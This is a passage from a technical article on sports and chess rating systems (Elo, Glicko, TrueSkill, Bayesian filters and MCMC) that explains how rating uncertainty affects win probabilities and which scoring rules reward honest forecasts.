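Professional leagues are well inside that range. Lopez and colleagues' win rates for the best teams suggest standard deviations of roughly 160 points in the NFL and 40 in baseball, and luck inflates both estimates. Strengths vary much more in a chess federation that includes beginners and masters, and averaging may matter as much or more there.

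### Evidence from chess

The best-known measurement comes from Glickman's survey "A Comprehensive Guide to Chess Ratings". According to Regan's post, players with a 200-point advantage scored about 72%, while the Elo formula gives almost 76%. The formula gives 72% for an advantage of about 164 points, so the ratings overstated the gap by a factor of 1.22.

Glickman attributes the shortfall to uncertainty in the ratings. The right forecast for every game would be 50% if nobody knew anything about the players' strengths, and the formula would be right if everyone knew them exactly. Real ratings are somewhere in between, so favourites should win more than half their games but less often than the formula predicts.

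The luck in Elo's own updates explains only part of the four-percentage-point gap. Averaging could produce the whole gap only if the error in each rating had a standard deviation of about 130 points, but with a *K* of 32 this luck contributes only about 53. If the true strengths in the pool have a standard deviation of 300 points, the two effects together lower the forecast only to 74.6%. Reaching 72% requires other errors in chess ratings. These probably exist, since some players compete rarely, newcomers have short records, and the ratings of fast-improving juniors lag behind their play. The 72% figure is therefore good evidence that the formula overrates favourites, but it doesn't measure how much each effect contributes.

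Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* found the same bias in about 2.1 million tournament games played after 1990 between players rated 2000 or higher. Berg subtracted the expected score from the actual score in each game and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope implies that the formula overrates a 200-point favourite by about two percentage points, roughly half the bias Glickman found. Stronger players may have more accurate ratings, which would explain a smaller bias, but Berg didn't check this.

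Elo also overrates favourites at larger rating gaps. Jeff Sonas plotted more than 166,000 games in ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*. Favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games at a 400-point gap and 87.4% in 789 games at a 401-point gap, or 87.8% overall, while Elo's expected score is 90.9%. Chance could plausibly move the overall score by about 0.8 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Szczecinski notes that Sonas found a scale about 1.25 times the nominal one but didn't explain it, and attributes the larger scale to errors in the ratings.

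### Could something else explain it?

Draws could contribute to the overrating by changing the shape of the curve, though they don't bias the comparison directly, because the expected score already includes them. In Davidson's standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to include draws, the expected score follows the logistic curve exactly only when equal players draw half their games. Berg found that equally rated players drew between 35% and 55%. If equal players draw a third of the time, and the two curves agree for small gaps, the model gives a 200-point favourite 75.7% instead of 76.0%, which accounts for 0.3 of the four percentage points of overrating.

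White's advantage explains even less. Berg estimated it at about 35 points. If a 200-point favourite has White in half of the games, the effective gap is 235 points in those games and 165 in the others, and the average expected score is 75.8%.

The curve itself could be wrong, but Elo's original normal curve also gives about 76% at 200 points. Sonas suggested that chess may be so chaotic that no player can score above some maximum below 100%, however large the gap. A ceiling of about 92% would lower a 200-point favourite's expected score to 72%, but it would also lower a 400-point favourite's to 84.6%, well below the 87.8% Sonas observed. Dividing every gap by 1.22 gives the 400-point favourite 86.9%, which is closer. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 72% and the 87.8% come from different sets of games.

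A better test would compare players with long and short records. Rating error should matter less for players with long records, while a wrong curve should distort predictions equally for everyone. If the shortfall disappeared among players with long records, rating error would be the likely cause. Berg's analysis doesn't split the games this way, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

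Berg found the opposite in nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2900, where the higher-rated engine did better than the formula predicted. In Berg's example, an engine rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performed as if its rating were 119 points higher, and White's advantage accounts for only about 39 of those points.

The human bias may be psychological, perhaps because underdogs try harder or favourites play safe, but the engine result doesn't establish this. The engines' ratings come from a different list, with its own method and pool of competitors. If that list compresses the gaps between ratings, it would produce the same reversal with no psychology involved. The engine result does show that favourites don't fall short of the logistic curve in every large set of chess games.

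### When the effect vanishes or reverses

Both effects disappear as the ratings become exact. How exact they need to be depends on the league, because regression to the mean grows with the size of the errors relative to the spread of true strengths. Errors of 42 points hardly matter in a pool where strengths vary by 300 points, but in a league where strengths vary by 40, more than half of a typical rating gap is noise.

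The forecaster also has to know whether the ratings already include shrinkage. A posterior mean from a model with a realistic prior does, because the prior pulls uncertain players towards the average. The forecast then only needs a correction for averaging over the remaining uncertainty, which is why Glicko uses *g* with no separate factor for regression to the mean. Applying both corrections to estimates that have already regressed makes favourites look too weak. In the example with a *K* of 60, shrinking a 200-point gap to 149 and then dividing by the full factor of 1.41 gives 64.7% instead of the correct 69.3%.

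A lopsided posterior can reverse the averaging effect. A commenter on Regan's post objected that rating errors needn't be symmetric, and Regan accepted the point. Suppose a favourite has a 90% chance of being 100 points stronger than the opponent, and a 10% chance of carrying an injury that makes it 800 points weaker than the opponent. The average gap is 10 points, for which Elo gives a 51.4% chance of winning, but the real chance is 0.9 × 64% plus 0.1 × 1%, or 57.7%. The plug-in forecast underrates the favourite because the possible injury cuts the average gap from 100 points to 10, but cuts the win probability only from 64% to 57.7%.

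The most common reversal happens when ratings are new. If everyone starts on the same number, the ratings need time to spread out, and until they do the gaps are too small. Szczecinski gives the speed. On average, the fraction of a true gap that has appeared in the ratings after *n* games each is

$$c = 1-e^{-nK/(4s)}.$$

With a *K* of 20 and ten games each, *c* is about 25%, so two players whose true strengths differ by 200 points will have ratings about 50 points apart. Elo will then give the stronger player a 57% chance of winning, when the true chance is 76%.

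Luck also pushes the ratings apart during this period, so the two errors work against each other. The variance from luck after *n* games is about *v*(1 − *e*^(−*nK*/2*s*)), which equals *vc*(2 − *c*). The rating gap is then right on average when the expected true gap, given the rating gap, equals the rating gap. That requires

$$\frac{c\,v_\theta}{c^2v_\theta+v\,c(2-c)}=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=\frac{v_\theta-2v}{v_\theta-v}.$$

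For the league in Szczecinski's simulation, *c* is 0.87 with a *K* of 20, and the players reach that value after about 71 games each. Before that, the ratings understate the gaps on average, and afterwards they overstate them. With a *K* of 60, the switch comes after only seven or eight games. The calculation leaves out the small effect of averaging and assumes that true strengths don't change.

The same Elo formula can underrate favourites when a rating system is new and overrate them later. Some systems stay in the early phase for years, as FIFA's ratings of men's national teams did, because most teams play too few matches that count for much. Stretching the scale by a standard factor of 1.2 or 1.4 during that phase would make the forecasts worse.

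## How is uncertainty about strength estimated and turned into a win probability?

To allow for rating error, a forecaster has to know how large it is for each player. The strength of someone who plays every week is better known than that of someone returning after two years away. All the methods below combine a prior with results to get some version of the posterior distribution, and they differ mainly in how much of it they keep. Glicko keeps two numbers per player, while a full simulation keeps thousands of possible values for the strength of every team or player in the league.

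### Glicko

Glicko represents belief about a player's strength as a normal distribution whose mean is the player's rating and whose standard deviation is the rating deviation (RD). New players start with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350. Organisers group games into rating periods, which can last from minutes to months, and Glicko processes all the games in a period together.

Before looking at the results, Glicko widens the RD to allow for changes in strength since the player last competed:

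$$\mathrm{RD}=\min\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{RD}_{\text{old}}^2+c^2t},\;350\right).$$

Here *t* is the number of rating periods since the player's last games, and *c* sets how fast uncertainty grows. One way to choose *c* is to decide how long an established player must be inactive before their rating is as uncertain as a newcomer's. If an RD of 50 should grow to 350 over 100 periods, *c* is √((350² − 50²)/100), or about 34.6. After ten inactive periods, that player's RD is about 120.

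The results then move the rating and shrink the RD:

$$r'=r+q\,\mathrm{RD}'^2\sum_j g_j(s_j-E_j),\qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{RD}'^2}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RD}^2}+\frac{1}{d^2},\qquad \frac{1}{d^2}=q^2\sum_j g_j^2E_j(1-E_j).$$

The result against opponent *j* is $s_j$, and $E_j$ is the expected score from the Elo formula after the factor $g_j$ shrinks the rating gap. In the update, $g_j$ depends only on the opponent's RD. The reciprocal of a variance measures information, so the middle formula adds the information from the new games, 1/*d*², to what was already known. A game provides the most information when the players are evenly matched and the opponent's RD is small.

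Needham (2013), in *Glicko Rating System*, reproduces Glickman's worked example in code. A player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats one opponent and loses to two others:

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | *g* | Expected score *E* | Result | *g*(*s* − *E*) | *g*²*E*(1 − *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.995 | 0.639 | win | +0.359 | 0.228 |
| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | loss | −0.412 | 0.223 |
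| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | loss | −0.219 | 0.111 |
| Total | | | 1.374 | 1 point | −0.272 | 0.562 |

The total information gives a *d*² of about 53,686. The new variance is 1/(1/40,000 + 1/53,686), or 22,922, so the RD falls from 200 to 151.4. Multiplying 22,922 by *q* gives 132, which corresponds to Elo's *K*. The rating changes by 132 × (−0.272), or −35.9 points, to 1464.1. The game against the 1700 player provides only about half as much information as either of the others, largely because that opponent's strength is very uncertain.

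The same three results would lower the rating of a player with an RD of 50 by less than 4 points and that of a newcomer with an RD of 350 by about 58. Two opponents' ratings can therefore change by very different amounts after a game. On the help pages of FICS, an internet chess server, Glickman gives the example of two players rated 1700, one of whom has not played for a while. If the returning player has an RD of 200 and the regular player an RD of 50, a win for the returning player raises their rating by 86 points and lowers the regular player's by 6.

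Glicko's update approximates the peak of the posterior. Elo only takes a small step toward the peak, whereas Glicko also uses the curvature at the old rating to estimate how far away the peak is, then moves the rating there in a single Newton step. The approximation is very accurate in the worked example, where a second step would move the rating by only 0.03 points.

Glicko's approximation works much less well for a newcomer with lopsided results. If a new player wins all ten games of a period against opponents known to be exactly 1500, Glicko gives a rating of 1816 and a rating deviation (RD) of 105. The true peak of the posterior is at 1962, and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of 188. Glicko measures the curvature at 1500, where ten games give a lot of information. But a player near 1960 is expected to win almost every time, so ten wins give little information about exactly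 how strong the player is. Processing the games one at a time gives a rating of 1902 and an RD of 137, which is closer but still too confident.

### Glicko-2 and volatility

In Glicko, the constant *c* is the same for every player. Glicko-2 replaces it with a volatility σ for each player, which measures how much that player's strength tends to change from one period to the next. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) aims to catch sudden surges in skill. Results that don't fit a player's rating should produce a larger change than usual, and a series of them should raise the uncertainty.

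The algorithm compares how surprising the results were with how surprising they should have been. It works in units of strength, about 174 Elo points each. Let Δ be the change in strength that the period's games suggest on their own, *v* the variance of that suggestion and φ the player's RD. If the player's strength has a volatility of σ′, then Δ should have a variance of $D=\varphi^2+v+\sigma'^2$. Glicko-2 picks the σ′ that maximises

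$$-\tfrac12\ln D-\frac{\Delta^2}{2D}-\frac{(\ln\sigma'^2-\ln\sigma^2)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The first two terms favour a volatility that fits the size of the surprise. The last term keeps the new volatility close to the old one, and a smaller τ keeps it closer. The new volatility σ′ then replaces *c* in the step that widens the RD, and the rest of the update is the same as in Glicko.

R Documentation's *glicko2* page uses Glickman's three-game example with a volatility of 0.06 and a τ of 0.5. The results imply a drop of about 84 points, much smaller than the typical surprise of around 306 for this player. The volatility therefore barely changes, and the player ends with a rating of 1464.1 and an RD of 151.5, almost the same as in Glicko.

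With these settings, even an extraordinary rating period has little effect on a player's volatility. Suppose an established player with an RD of 50 wins ten games out of ten against equally rated opponents whose strengths are well known. The volatility rises only from 0.0600 to 0.0602, and the RD falls to 46. Glicko-2 would differ greatly from Glicko only after a long run of such periods.

Some sites also leave out the rating periods. According to a commentary based on its source code, the chess site Lichess rates games one at a time, which defeats most of the purpose of volatility. In a single game between equals, Δ² always equals *v*, which is smaller than *D*, so the volatility falls whoever wins. A favourite's win also lowers it. Each of ten straight wins is therefore unremarkable when rated separately, and only upsets can raise the volatility.

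### Kalman-type filters and TrueSkill

Duffield, Power and Rimella (2024), in *A state-space perspective on modelling and inference for online skill rating*, describe Glicko and several rival rating systems as different ways of solving the same problem. In their model, each player's strength drifts randomly over time, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and the result of each game depends only on the two players' strengths at that moment. For each game, a filter increases the uncertainty about each player's strength to account for the time since that player's last game, then uses the new result to reduce it.

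The Kalman filter does this exactly when the observations are straight-line functions of the unknown quantity plus normal noise. Wins and losses don't fit that description, so the extended Kalman filter approximates the win curve near the current estimates. This is close to what Glicko does. The extended Kalman filter can also handle draws properly, whereas Glicko counts a draw as half a win and gives no separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Duffield and colleagues use a model with a draw margin ε:

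$$P(\text{win})=f(x-\varepsilon),\qquad P(\text{draw})=f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x-\varepsilon),\qquad P(\text{loss})=1-f(x+\varepsilon),$$

where *x* is the gap in strength and *f* is the logistic curve. If equal players draw a third of their games, ε is ln 2, or about 120 Elo points. A 200-point favourite then wins 61% of games, draws 25% and loses 14%.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, uses the normal curve instead. This has a practical advantage, because averaging a normal curve over normal uncertainty gives another normal curve. The forecast needs no approximation:

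$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R_A-R_B}{C}\right),\qquad C^2=\mathrm{RD}_A^2+\mathrm{RD}_B^2+L^2,$$

where *L* is the standard deviation of the luck in a game. With an *L* of 278 Elo points, which roughly matches the logistic curve, a 200-point favourite has a 76.4% chance of winning if both strengths are known exactly and 73.9% if both players have an RD of 100.

After a game, the exact belief about each player is slightly lopsided. TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, a technique known as moment matching. If A wins, *t* is the rating gap divided by *C*, and *V* is the height of the normal curve at *t* divided by Φ(*t*), then

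$$R_A'=R_A+\frac{\mathrm{RD}_A^2}{C}\,V,\qquad \mathrm{RD}_A'^2=\mathrm{RD}_A^2\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{RD}_A^2}{C^2}\,V(V+t)\right).$$

For the returning player and the regular, both rated 1700, this gives changes of +92 and −6, close to Glicko's +86 and −6. The two methods differ more after an upset. If the returning player were the favourite by 346 points, TrueSkill would cut the RD from 200 to 187 after a win but to 171 after a loss. Glicko gives 187 either way, because it calculates the curvature from the pre-game ratings, and on the logistic curve that curvature is the same for a win and a loss.

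The logistic curve has no such exact formula for the forecast, but averaging over a few well-chosen strengths approximates it closely. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) uses three values for each player's strength, which makes nine combinations. These are the rating itself, with a weight of 2/3, and the values √3 standard deviations above and below it, with a weight of 1/6 each. On the Elo curve, this gives a 200-point favourite a forecast of 73.4% when both players have an RD of 100, compared with an exact value of 73.3%.

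Duffield and colleagues also test two filters that don't assume strength is normally distributed. A particle filter represents each player's strength by many possible values. It moves each value at random to account for changes over time, gives more weight to the values that made the result likely, and resamples. The other filter restricts strength to a grid of fixed levels and updates the probability of each level exactly. Both can represent lopsided or two-peaked distributions, but the particle filter adds random noise, and the computation for the grid grows with the square of the number of levels.

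The normal approximation can also worsen forecasts indirectly, by leading to poor settings for the filter. These settings include how widely newcomers' strengths vary and how fast players' strengths drift, and Duffield and colleagues estimated them from past results. On women's tennis matches from 2019 to 2021, the approximation in TrueSkill2, a later version of TrueSkill, distorted the likelihood so much that the search missed the best settings. The particle and grid methods found them, and TrueSkill2 gave the worst forecasts for the 2022 matches.

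### A normal approximation for the whole league

These filters all update one player or one pair at a time. For a league of modest size, a forecaster can instead approximate the joint posterior of all the strengths. Whelan and Wodon do this in four steps in their college hockey model.

1. Find the mode, the single most probable set of strengths. A simple iteration does it: start with any strengths, compare each team's actual wins with its expected wins, adjust, and repeat.
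2. Work out how sharply the log posterior curves at the mode. The result is a table of numbers, the Hessian matrix *H*, with one row and one column per team. Its off-diagonal entry for teams *i* and *j* is $-n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of games between them and $p_{ij}$ is the win probability. The diagonal entry for team *i* is the sum of $n_{ik}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$ over all its opponents, plus a term from the prior.
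3. Invert the matrix. The inverse is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every strength and the covariance of every pair.
4. Draw many sets of strengths from the normal distribution with that centre and covariance, compute the win probability for each set, and average.

With a flat prior, the matrix has no ordinary inverse because the strength scale has no natural zero, so Whelan and Wodon fix the sum of the strengths at zero.

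On 9 March 2018, when Cornell was about to play Quinnipiac, the most probable strengths gave Cornell an 81.7% chance of winning a game. Averaging over a normal approximation to the uncertainty in those strengths lowered that to 80.0%. The difference implies the gap in strength between the teams had a standard deviation of about 0.6 units, or a little over 100 Elo points, after most of a season.

The method fails if the prior is flat and a team is unbeaten, because there is no finite mode to centre the approximation on.

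### What storing only variances loses

A covariance matrix for 60 teams holds 1,830 different numbers, while Glicko stores only 120 because it omits the covariances between teams. TrueSkill and the other filters omit them too. After each game, they compute a joint belief about the two players, then keep only the separate belief about each. Duffield and colleagues call this the decoupling approximation and describe it as nearly universal in practice, because the computation needed for an update then doesn't grow with the number of players.

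A small example shows the price. Two players each start with a normal prior that has a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. They play each other ten times and win five games each. In units of strength, the Hessian and its inverse are

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3.25&-2.5\\-2.5&3.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.58\\0.58&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ten games between two unknown players show that they are about equal, but not whether both are good or both are bad. Each strength therefore still has a standard deviation of 150 points, but the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.77, so the standard deviation of the gap is only 102 points.

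Glicko treats ten games against one uncertain opponent as games against ten different opponents, whose rating errors would partly cancel out. It therefore lowers each player's RD to 109, when 150 is right, and understates the uncertainty about how these players compare with everyone else. It also leaves out the covariance between their ratings, so it puts the standard deviation of the gap at 154 points instead of 102, which overstates the uncertainty about how they compare with each other.

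Glicko also doesn't update a player's rating when a past opponent's rating changes. Suppose the two players have just tied 5–5, and one then does well against outsiders, raising the estimate of that player's strength by 100 points. Because of the tie, the other player's estimate should rise by about 77 points, but in Glicko it doesn't change until that player's next game.

The loss is much smaller when every team plays every other team. If 20 equal teams each play 38 games, and the prior standard deviation is 160 points, the gap between two teams has a standard deviation of 73 points after the season. A single Glicko update at the end of the season gives 83. The covariances matter most when small groups of teams mostly play each other, as in college football leagues.

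### Why reweighting became unstable with 60 teams

Whelan and Wodon's method approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, but the true posterior is somewhat skewed. Importance sampling is the standard way to correct for this. It weights each set of strengths drawn from the approximation by its true posterior density divided by its density under the approximation. The weighted average converges to the exact answer as the number of draws grows.

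With 60 teams, the weights became very uneven. In four runs of 20,000 draws, the largest weights were about 80 to 140 times the average. This happened because of the number of dimensions. Only the differences between the 60 strengths matter, which leaves 59 dimensions, and a random draw from a normal distribution in 59 dimensions typically lies about √59, or 7.7, standard deviations from the centre. The approximation is good near the peak, but nearly all the draws fall between 5 and 10 standard deviations out, where small errors in its shape have built up.

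Errors in the weights build up quickly as dimensions are added. As a rough calculation, suppose each dimension adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the logarithm of the weight. With one dimension, the weighted sample is about as precise as an equally weighted sample 96% of its size. With 59 dimensions, the errors combine to a standard deviation of 1.54 and that figure falls to about 9%, so 20,000 weighted draws are equivalent to fewer than 2,000 equally weighted ones.

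How much this matters depends on the question. The four runs put Cornell's chance of winning a single game between 81.4% and 81.8%, and they agreed just as closely for a best-of-three series. But repeated runs gave vastly different probabilities for the exact sequence of results in a whole national tournament. That probability is tiny and depends heavily on a few sets of strengths, so one draw with a large weight can dominate the estimate. Without the weights, repeated runs for the tournaments agreed.

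The usual remedy in low dimensions is a distribution with heavier tails, but Whelan and Wodon point out that this would put the draws even further from the peak. They suggest trying a skewed distribution instead.

The reweighted forecast for Cornell, just under 82%, is almost the same as the plug-in forecast of 81.7%. Whelan and Wodon consider this a coincidence in which the correction for skewness cancelled the correction for uncertainty. The corrections did not fully cancel for the series, where the plug-in forecast was 91.1%, the normal approximation gave 88.2%, and reweighting gave just under 90%.

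### Choosing the prior

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets four requirements for a prior in a rating system that has to be fair:

- It treats all teams alike.
- It treats winning and losing symmetrically.
- Its total probability is finite, so that it can be rescaled to one.
- Adding a team that has played nobody leaves the forecasts for the others unchanged.

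A flat prior over strengths fails the third requirement, and the maximum-entropy prior, though a natural-looking candidate, fails the fourth. The maximum-entropy prior has the same effect as adding one win each way between every pair of teams, so in a larger league each team would get more imaginary games, and the prior would pull each team's strength harder towards the others.

Two simple families pass all four tests. One gives each strength an independent normal distribution. The other is the generalized logistic prior, which gives each strength λ a density proportional to

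$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}\right)^{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The first bracket is the chance of beating a team of strength zero, and the second is the chance of losing to it, so the prior equals the likelihood of η wins and η losses against an average opponent. Adding these "fictitious games" to the real ones and fitting by maximum likelihood gives the mode of the posterior. Early college hockey ratings added half a win and half a loss for each team, which corresponds to an η of one half.

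This reading makes it possible to judge a prior by how many games it is worth:

| η | Fictitious games | Standard deviation of prior (Elo points) | Rating above average after going 16–0 against average teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 546 | 607 |
| 1 | 2 | 315 | 492 |
| 2 | 4 | 197 | 382 |
| 5 | 10 | 116 | 249 |

A forecaster can choose η to match how much strengths vary in a league. The rough figure of 160 points for the NFL corresponds to about six fictitious games, compared with 16 real ones, and the 40 points for baseball correspond to about 76, compared with 162.

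The normal prior pulls extreme strength estimates toward the average more strongly than the logistic prior does. It shifts a team's expected wins by λ/σ², which grows with the team's strength, while the logistic prior never shifts them by more than η wins. The choice of prior matters most for unbeaten teams and very little for teams with long, mixed records. Whelan and Wodon found that 17 national tournaments were too few to show whether a flat prior or a logistic prior with η = 1 gave better forecasts.

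When strengths change over time, the prior also includes how fast they change. Glickman estimated this speed for the International Correspondence Chess Federation from 392,658 games among 8,976 players, played from 2016 to 2022 and split into 25 three-month periods. He gave players with an existing rating a prior standard deviation of 100 points, and started unrated players at 1800 with a standard deviation of 250. He then ran the filter through the first 20 periods and chose the settings that best predicted each of the last five from the periods before it.

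The speed that predicted best was about 80 Elo points per quarter. The federation's officials rejected it, partly because it would have given many strong players ratings above 3000, which members would not have believed. The federation adopted 25 points instead. If a player with a standard deviation of 60 stops playing for a year, the standard deviation rises to 171 points at the faster speed but only to 78 at the slower one. The adopted system also stops adding uncertainty once a player's standard deviation reaches 120 points, on the reasoning that a long absence shouldn't erase everything learned about an experienced player. An organisation's published uncertainty can therefore reflect what its members will accept as well as what predicts best, so a forecaster may do better to re-estimate it.

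### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimates the posterior without approximating it as normal. It starts from some set of strengths and repeatedly proposes a small change, accepting or rejecting it by a rule that makes the chain visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The visited values are a sample from the joint posterior and preserve its covariances and skewness. Because the chain moves step by step, MCMC doesn't require a guess at the posterior's shape in advance, as importance sampling does.

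Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2025), in *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, fitted football models this way to five seasons of the German, English and Spanish top divisions, from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Each team has an attacking and a defensive strength, and the goals in a match follow, in the simplest version, two Poisson distributions with means

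$$\ln(\text{home goals})=\beta_0+h+\text{att}_{\text{home}}+\text{def}_{\text{away}},\qquad \ln(\text{away goals})=\beta_0+\text{att}_{\text{away}}+\text{def}_{\text{home}},$$

where *h* is home advantage and a larger defensive number means a weaker defence. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues split each season into halves, which makes ten periods, and the prior for each strength is a normal distribution centred on its value in the period before. A 20-team league therefore has at least 400 strengths to estimate.

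They ran four chains of 2,000 steps and discarded the first half of each, because early steps still depend on where the chain began. That leaves 4,000 sets of strengths. Each set gives a probability for every scoreline, and adding up the probabilities of the scorelines in which the home side scores more gives its chance of winning. The average of that chance over the 4,000 sets is the posterior predictive probability of a home win.

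Macrì-Demartino and colleagues introduce a new prior on how much strengths change between periods. Earlier models used one speed of change throughout, or one for attack and one for defence. The new model estimates a separate speed for each period and each type of strength, so it can give less weight to old results after a summer of transfers. Its "spike-and-slab" prior is a mixture of two distributions for the precision, which is one divided by the variance of the change. The spike has 1% of the weight and is concentrated near a precision of 100, at which a typical change moves a team's expected goals by about 10%. The slab has the other 99% and covers low precisions, which allow much larger changes.

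This prior is odd in two ways. The slab hardly ever produces a precision above 15, so the model gives little probability to typical changes between about 10% and 30% of expected goals, a plausible range for half a season. Each speed also applies to every team in the league, so a new coach at one club can't loosen the prior for that club alone, although coaching changes are among the reasons Macrì-Demartino and colleagues give for the method.

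Random error from the simulation is usually a minor problem by comparison. If a win probability has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the posterior, 4,000 independent draws estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.2 points. Successive steps of a chain resemble each other, so the real error is larger, but it would still be only about 0.5 points if the sample were worth 400 independent draws. Running the chains for longer reduces this error but does not correct any fault in the prior.

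The larger obstacle is computation. Every new round of results changes the posterior, so the forecaster has to run the chains again. That is manageable for a few hundred strengths, but Glickman's correspondence chess data, with 8,976 players and 25 periods, would require estimating more than 224,000. He judged full simulation impractical on that scale and used a filter instead, because an organisation that rates players as they play mainly needs their current strengths, not their whole history.

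## Which scoring rules reward honest win probabilities?

Glicko, TrueSkill and a full simulation can give different win probabilities for the same game. To find out which one forecasts best, you have to score them against results, but some popular scoring rules favour forecasters who exaggerate their confidence.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number, with lower being better here. Suppose the true chance of a win is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The rule is proper if no other *q* has a lower expected score than *q* = *p*, and strictly proper if every other *q* has a higher one.

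The Brier score is (1 − *q*)² after a win and *q*² after a loss. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives a one-line proof that it is strictly proper:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

The expected log score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope as *q* changes is

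$$-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)},$$

which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it. The expected score therefore has a single minimum, at *q* = *p*.

Forecasters never know *p*, but for any given forecast, the expected score under either rule is linear in *p*. A forecaster with a posterior distribution for *p* therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its mean, which is the posterior predictive probability of a win.

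### Correct picks and linear scores

The simplest score is the share of games in which the forecaster picked the winner. If a favourite has a 75% chance of winning, forecasters who say 51% and 99% both pick the favourite and are right 75% of the time, so they score the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this score as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls.

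Counting correct picks can't show whether allowing for uncertainty improves forecasts. Glicko's factor *g*, for example, might lower a favourite's win probability from 76% to 74% without changing the pick.

A linear score is worse. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, so a 75% forecast costs 0.25 after a win and 0.75 after a loss. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+(1-2p)\,q.$$

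If *p* is above one half, the expected penalty falls steadily as *q* rises, so the best forecast is 100%. For the 75% favourite, the expected penalty is 0.375 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, uses this score as its example of an improper one. Ranking forecasters by the average probability they gave to the winners has the same flaw.

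### Confident misses

The log and Brier scores differ most when a strong favourite loses.

| Forecast for the favourite | Brier, favourite wins | Brier, favourite loses | Log, favourite wins | Log, favourite loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
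| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its Brier score if the team loses, but adds 2.3 to its log score. For the 75% favourite, forecasts of 51% and 99% are both 24 points off, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.245. Their expected log scores are 0.683 and 1.159, so the 99% forecast does much worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.693. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) reports that, in general, the log score penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises both equally.

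The log score is also more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. If an outsider's real chance is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the expected Brier score is 0.00008 worse than the best possible. A forecast of 50.9% for an even game worsens it by the same amount. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the error about the outsider is about 40 times the penalty for the error about the even game. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the log score depends on relative differences between probabilities and the Brier score on absolute ones.

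A threshold score records only whether a forecast fell on the right side of some probability *c*, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to bet at those odds. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, every proper score for two outcomes is a weighted mix of threshold scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights each by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

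A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite log score, which can outweigh thousands of good forecasts. This is harsh, but the forecast said the event couldn't happen, and a gambler who had staked everything on that would be bankrupt. The usual safeguard, which MacKay (2025) calls Cromwell's rule in *Who has the best probabilities?*, is never to forecast exactly 0 or 1. A posterior predictive probability from a sensible prior is never exactly 0 or 1, but a plug-in forecast for an unbeaten team may be. Some software replaces 0 with a tiny number, which makes the average score depend on the number chosen. A floor of one in a million turns an infinite score into 13.8, and a floor of one in a thousand trillion turns it into 34.5.

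### The log score as evidence

Unlike the Brier score, the log score is directly related to the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. Suppose two models forecast the same games in order, each using the earlier results. Multiplying a model's probabilities for what actually happened gives the probability it assigned to the whole run of results. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' products, so its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores.

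For the team that won eight games out of ten, a forecaster with a uniform prior starts at 1/2 and then follows Laplace's rule. The probabilities this forecaster gave to the ten actual results multiply to 1/495, whatever order the wins and losses came in. A forecaster who says 50% every time gives the same run a probability of 1/1,024, so the Bayes factor is 1,024/495, or 2.07, in favour of the first forecaster. Their total log scores are 6.20 and 6.93, and the difference of 0.73 is ln 2.07. The first forecaster's total Brier score, unlike the total log score, would depend on the order of the results.

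A single game provides little evidence about which forecast is better. When the true win probability is 75%, a 75% forecast has a slightly better average log score than an 80% forecast, but over 100 games this difference adds up to a typical Bayes factor of only about 2 in favor of the 75% forecast.

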